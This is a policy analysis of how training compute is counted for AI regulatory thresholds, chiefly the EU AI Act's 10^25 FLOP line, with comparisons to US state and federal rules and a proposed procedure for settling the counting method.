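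The formula based on parameters is also an approximation, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage. The Commission says that companies can ignore this work if the model's parameter count is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage. It seems to have misread its source, a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which compares the passage's length with the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). A model with 120 billion parameters might have a width of 12,000. By the paper's formula, if it were trained on passages of 14,400 tokens, comparing the tokens would add about 10 per cent to the training compute, which is again enough to cross the line. A specialist can catch this sort of mistake by reading a draft closely, whereas voting on the draft wouldn't reveal it.

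Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, a company that puts the larger number into the formula will overstate its compute fifteenfold.

### What a counting standard has to settle

The Commission has answered many of the counting questions for the EU, but several of its answers leave room for argument.

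**Synthetic data.** The Commission counts the compute used to generate training data, including data the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But none of it counts if the data are publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell synthetic data from other public text. In the first example above, the company could apparently get back under the threshold by putting its synthetic text online.

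**Reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. The Commission wants companies to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, except for the training of separate "reward models" that score the attempts. It doesn't mention the compute used to generate the attempts. Suppose the 120-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from half a trillion of them. The learning adds about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which leaves the model under the line at 9.7 × 10^24. Writing the attempts takes another 1.2 × 10^24, which puts the model over the line. By analogy with synthetic data, the attempts should count, but a standard ought to make this explicit.

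**Abandoned runs.** A company need not count experiments that only taught its engineers something, or failed attempts at making synthetic data. It is less clear whether it must count the lost days when a long run goes wrong and the engineers restart it from a copy saved ten days earlier. A count based on tokens would leave those days out because they did not contribute to the finished model. A count based on hardware would include them unless the company subtracted them, and in the example ten more days at 35 per cent would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

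The two methods can also give different results when software saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The Commission excludes this repeated work, but a chip's utilisation figure may include it. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight, so the hardware figure would be a third too high.

Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger "parent". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. A company could therefore train a model with 10^26 FLOP, never release it, and sell a distilled version with a reported total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

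Chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This is simple, but a company that estimates compute from a chip's peak speed then has to use the speed for the precision it trained with. Using the wrong speed could halve the estimate. The EU counts only floating-point operations, while the American rules also count integer operations.

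When the original developer trains a model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, so the added compute counts toward the model's total. As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties for the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead.

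The Commission made the limit relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. This is sensible, but it leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. If a second company adds 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9.4 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25. The second company does not become the provider, because it added only 11 per cent of the original compute, and the first company did not do the extra training. Apparently neither has to notify anyone, although the Commission could still designate the model as risky because of its abilities.

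**Permitted error.** An estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. This margin is generous to a company still planning a run, but it is wide compared with the distances in these examples. If a company reports 9.4 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, a company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute but need not notify. A standard could keep the 30 per cent margin for plans and require 10 per cent once training is over, when the company has its logs.

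The Commission tells companies to document their assumptions and to report total training compute to two significant figures, with a description of the method. Its guidelines do not provide for routine audits of these figures. A counting standard would have to specify which logs companies must keep, for how long, and whether anyone besides the Commission may see them.

### Existing thresholds and who wrote them

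Legislators or officials wrote every existing compute threshold, and none of them needed the consent of a committee of affected interests.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Expert and stakeholder input |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notification within two weeks; duties to assess and reduce systemic risk | The Commission must consult experts named by member states before changing the threshold |
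| Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model; one-third for modifications | Decides who counts as a provider | Public consultation and a pool of experts, with no power to block the text |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Incident reporting; published safety frameworks for developers with revenue above $500 million | A yearly review of the definitions must consider input from academics, industry and others |
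| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025) | 10^26 operations | Similar duties, from January 2027 | Ordinary legislative process |
| US federal proposal (2024) | 10^26 operations for models; 10^20 per second for computing clusters | Quarterly reports to the Commerce Department | Pilot survey and public comment; never became final |

Of these texts, only the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain in detail how to count training compute. The AI Office published a working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), and took comments from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The Commission also took advice from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre, showed a draft to the member states on 30 June, and adopted the final text on 18 July. The process took three months, but the guidelines are not binding and only set out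 how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

In those three months, the Commission raised the threshold for treating a model as general-purpose from a proposed 10^22 FLOP to 10^23, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It also added a condition about what the model can produce, such as text or images. The Commission had based the threshold on real models with about a billion parameters, and it explains in a footnote that it excluded several research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. The remaining eight models range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

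This was a useful kind of dispute over evidence, since anyone could look at the sample and argue about what belonged in it. But the Commission does not say who raised the problem or whether anyone disagreed, so it's hard to tell whether the consultation or the experts deserve the credit.

After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to study the subject, and their report influenced the state's later law, SB 53. No law required legislators to follow the report or to explain where they departed from it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law before she signed it. The June version would also have covered some models distilled from a frontier model, a kind of model that the EU's counting method largely misses.

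Both state laws use compute mainly to decide which developers have duties. They leave open most questions about how to count it, and a developer that thinks it is below 10^26 has no regulator to report that to.

The federal proposal would have required developers to tell the government about their training plans. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to collect such reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government obtain information from industry for national defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey and published a proposed rule in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule. Technical objections had little to do with the proposal's failure, so a better method of counting compute would not have saved it.

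### Has the EU revised its threshold?

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the code of practice, also supported revising the threshold and wanted a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

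The Commission planned to brief governments that September. It had still not committed to updating the threshold by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. The European Union's omnibus of July 2026 does not seem to have changed the threshold. The Commission adopted the general-purpose guidelines on 18 July 2025, though a legal update on Mondaq gives the year as 2026, probably by mistake.

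### An illustrative procedure

The following procedure illustrates how the methods in earlier sections might work together for a reporting rule. No government or standards body has proposed it.

1. **Experts settle the counting method.** Several teams separately estimate the compute of the same completed training runs and compare their answers.
2. **Stakeholders negotiate the threshold and confidentiality.** Developers, companies that build on their models, outside evaluators and civil society groups bargain over who must report and who may see the figures.
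3. **Developers report for a trial year.** The regulator checks a sample of the reports, without fining anyone for an honest mistake.
4. **The regulator makes the rule binding.** It revises the method or the threshold first if the trial has gone badly, by criteria that everyone agreed in advance.

For the first step, the organisers might choose six training runs, including one with a lot of reinforcement learning, one that engineers had to restart, and one for a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. The developers' engineers would supply the logs and answer questions, but independent specialists would make the estimates. Suppose three teams examine the same run and report 9.3, 9.5 and 12.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the third team's figure is higher because it included calculations that were repeated to save memory. The experts could add a sentence to the method to fix this, and all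 the teams would then try again on a run they hadn't seen.

The experts should decide at the start how closely estimates of a run's training compute must agree, for example that nine in ten fall within 10 per cent of one another. They could then stop arguing about a clause once it no longer affected the results. Two companies with identical runs would report about the same number, although every team could still be leaving out the same part of the compute.

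Some counting questions are partly about policy. Experts can work out how much compute went into a parent model, but whether a small model's total should include its parent's compute depends on what the rule is for. The experts could calculate figures for each of the six runs both ways and let the negotiators choose.

Negotiation over the reporting threshold should begin only once the method for counting training compute is finished, just as an appliance's test should be settled before its minimum score. Otherwise a developer might accept a low threshold in return for leaving reinforcement learning out of the count.

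Confidentiality is one thing the parties can bargain over. An exact figure for training compute can reveal how much data a developer used. If a rival knows that a model has 120 billion parameters and took 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, it can calculate that the developer used about 13 trillion tokens. If the public sees only that the total was between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the rival can only narrow the answer to between 7 and 28 trillion tokens, which it could probably have guessed. Developers might accept a lower reporting threshold if the exact figure went only to the regulator and the public got a range.

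The negotiators would also need a deadline and a known fallback, and the simplest is that the regulator sets the threshold itself.

The trial year would resemble the drinking-water programme that collected data before the second round of limits, though on a much smaller scale. Developers would report every model above a low screening level, say 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so that the regulator could see how many models fell above and below each possible threshold. The parties might agree to send the method back to the experts if more than one in five audited reports was wrong by over 10 per cent.

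In the EU, this trial could not replace the existing duties, which have applied since August 2025. It could cover models below 10^25 FLOP on a voluntary basis, and the Commission could use the results in new guidelines or a delegated act. The procedure would take 20 months, allowing four for the comparison, four for the negotiation and twelve for the trial. That is longer than the Commission needed for its guidelines, and would be hard to justify if the only aim were to publish a counting method.

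### Compute as a proxy for risk

The most serious objection to these rules is that even an accurate count of training compute may not be very useful. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine compute thresholds. A developer can also make a model more capable without additional training by letting it work longer on each answer. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

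Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a company can match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using 1.25 × 10^24, so a reporting threshold of 10^25 no longer covers every model with the abilities that once worried legislators.

France and Germany asked the EU to raise its compute threshold, although more efficient training seems to be a reason to lower it. Either position can make sense, depending on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover models with a dangerous level of ability should fall as training gets more efficient, while one meant to cover only the leading models should rise as those models grow. The Act supports the second aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the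 most advanced models", and the Commission says that this is not a fixed level. But a model does not become harmless when a better one appears. The negotiators or, preferably, legislators should choose between the two aims.

Compute has an advantage over tests of abilities because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A regulator that relied only on tests would have to wait until the model existed. The Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to exceed the threshold.

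The proxy also matters less when it is only a first filter. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a company above it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The company has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't use its safeguards as an argument, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk. This arrangement is fairly good in principle, but it depends on the Commission having enough staff to find the dangerous small models, and LexisNexis describes the Commission as under-resourced.

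The trial year could show how poor a proxy training compute is for dangerous abilities. Participants would run the same few tests of those abilities on every model they reported. If nine of the ten highest-scoring models were above the proposed compute threshold, compute would be a useful filter. If only five were, the regulator should look for a better measure, or at least lower the threshold and count the parent model's compute for distilled models. Either result would be more informative than the present argument, which relies on individual examples of efficient small models and capable large ones.

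The objection is a good reason not to treat a model as safe just because its training compute falls below a threshold, but it is a much weaker reason not to collect compute figures.

### Whether companies would disclose their compute

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their training compute secret, and the Commission's guidelines already account for cases where a developer does not tell its business customers the figure.

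But developers that keep their training compute secret risk penalties under the AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers file their notifications through a confidential platform, so they can comply without telling competitors. A large company would have little reason to risk these penalties by refusing outright to report its training compute.

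The experts' comparison could fail more easily, because it needs detailed logs that developers might not want to share even in confidence. The experts could start with models whose makers publish the number of parameters, tokens and chip-hours, as the Commission did for its own examples. Those models are much smaller than the ones the rule is meant for, and may not include the difficult cases. If one large developer then agreed to share the logs from an old training run, its rivals would have a reason to do the same, since otherwise the experts would base the method on that company's practices.

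A company that reports a convenient number is harder to deal with than one that refuses to report. With 4,000 chips and 77 days, an engineer who wants to stay below 10^25 FLOP only has to assume that utilisation was 37 per cent instead of 38. The best defence is to require companies to use both methods for any model near the threshold and to explain any difference of more than 10 per cent. The regulator could also ask for bills from the company that rented out the chips, which are harder to adjust than an estimate. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, and an engineer who saw a colleague choose the lower figure would be a very good source.

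A regulator that receives enough reports can look for signs that companies are aiming to stay just under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, without inspecting any logs. If eight models were reported at between 9 × 10^24 and 10 × 10^24 FLOP and only one at between 10 × 10^24 and 11 × 10^24, the companies would probably be doing this, and the regulator could audit those eight models first.
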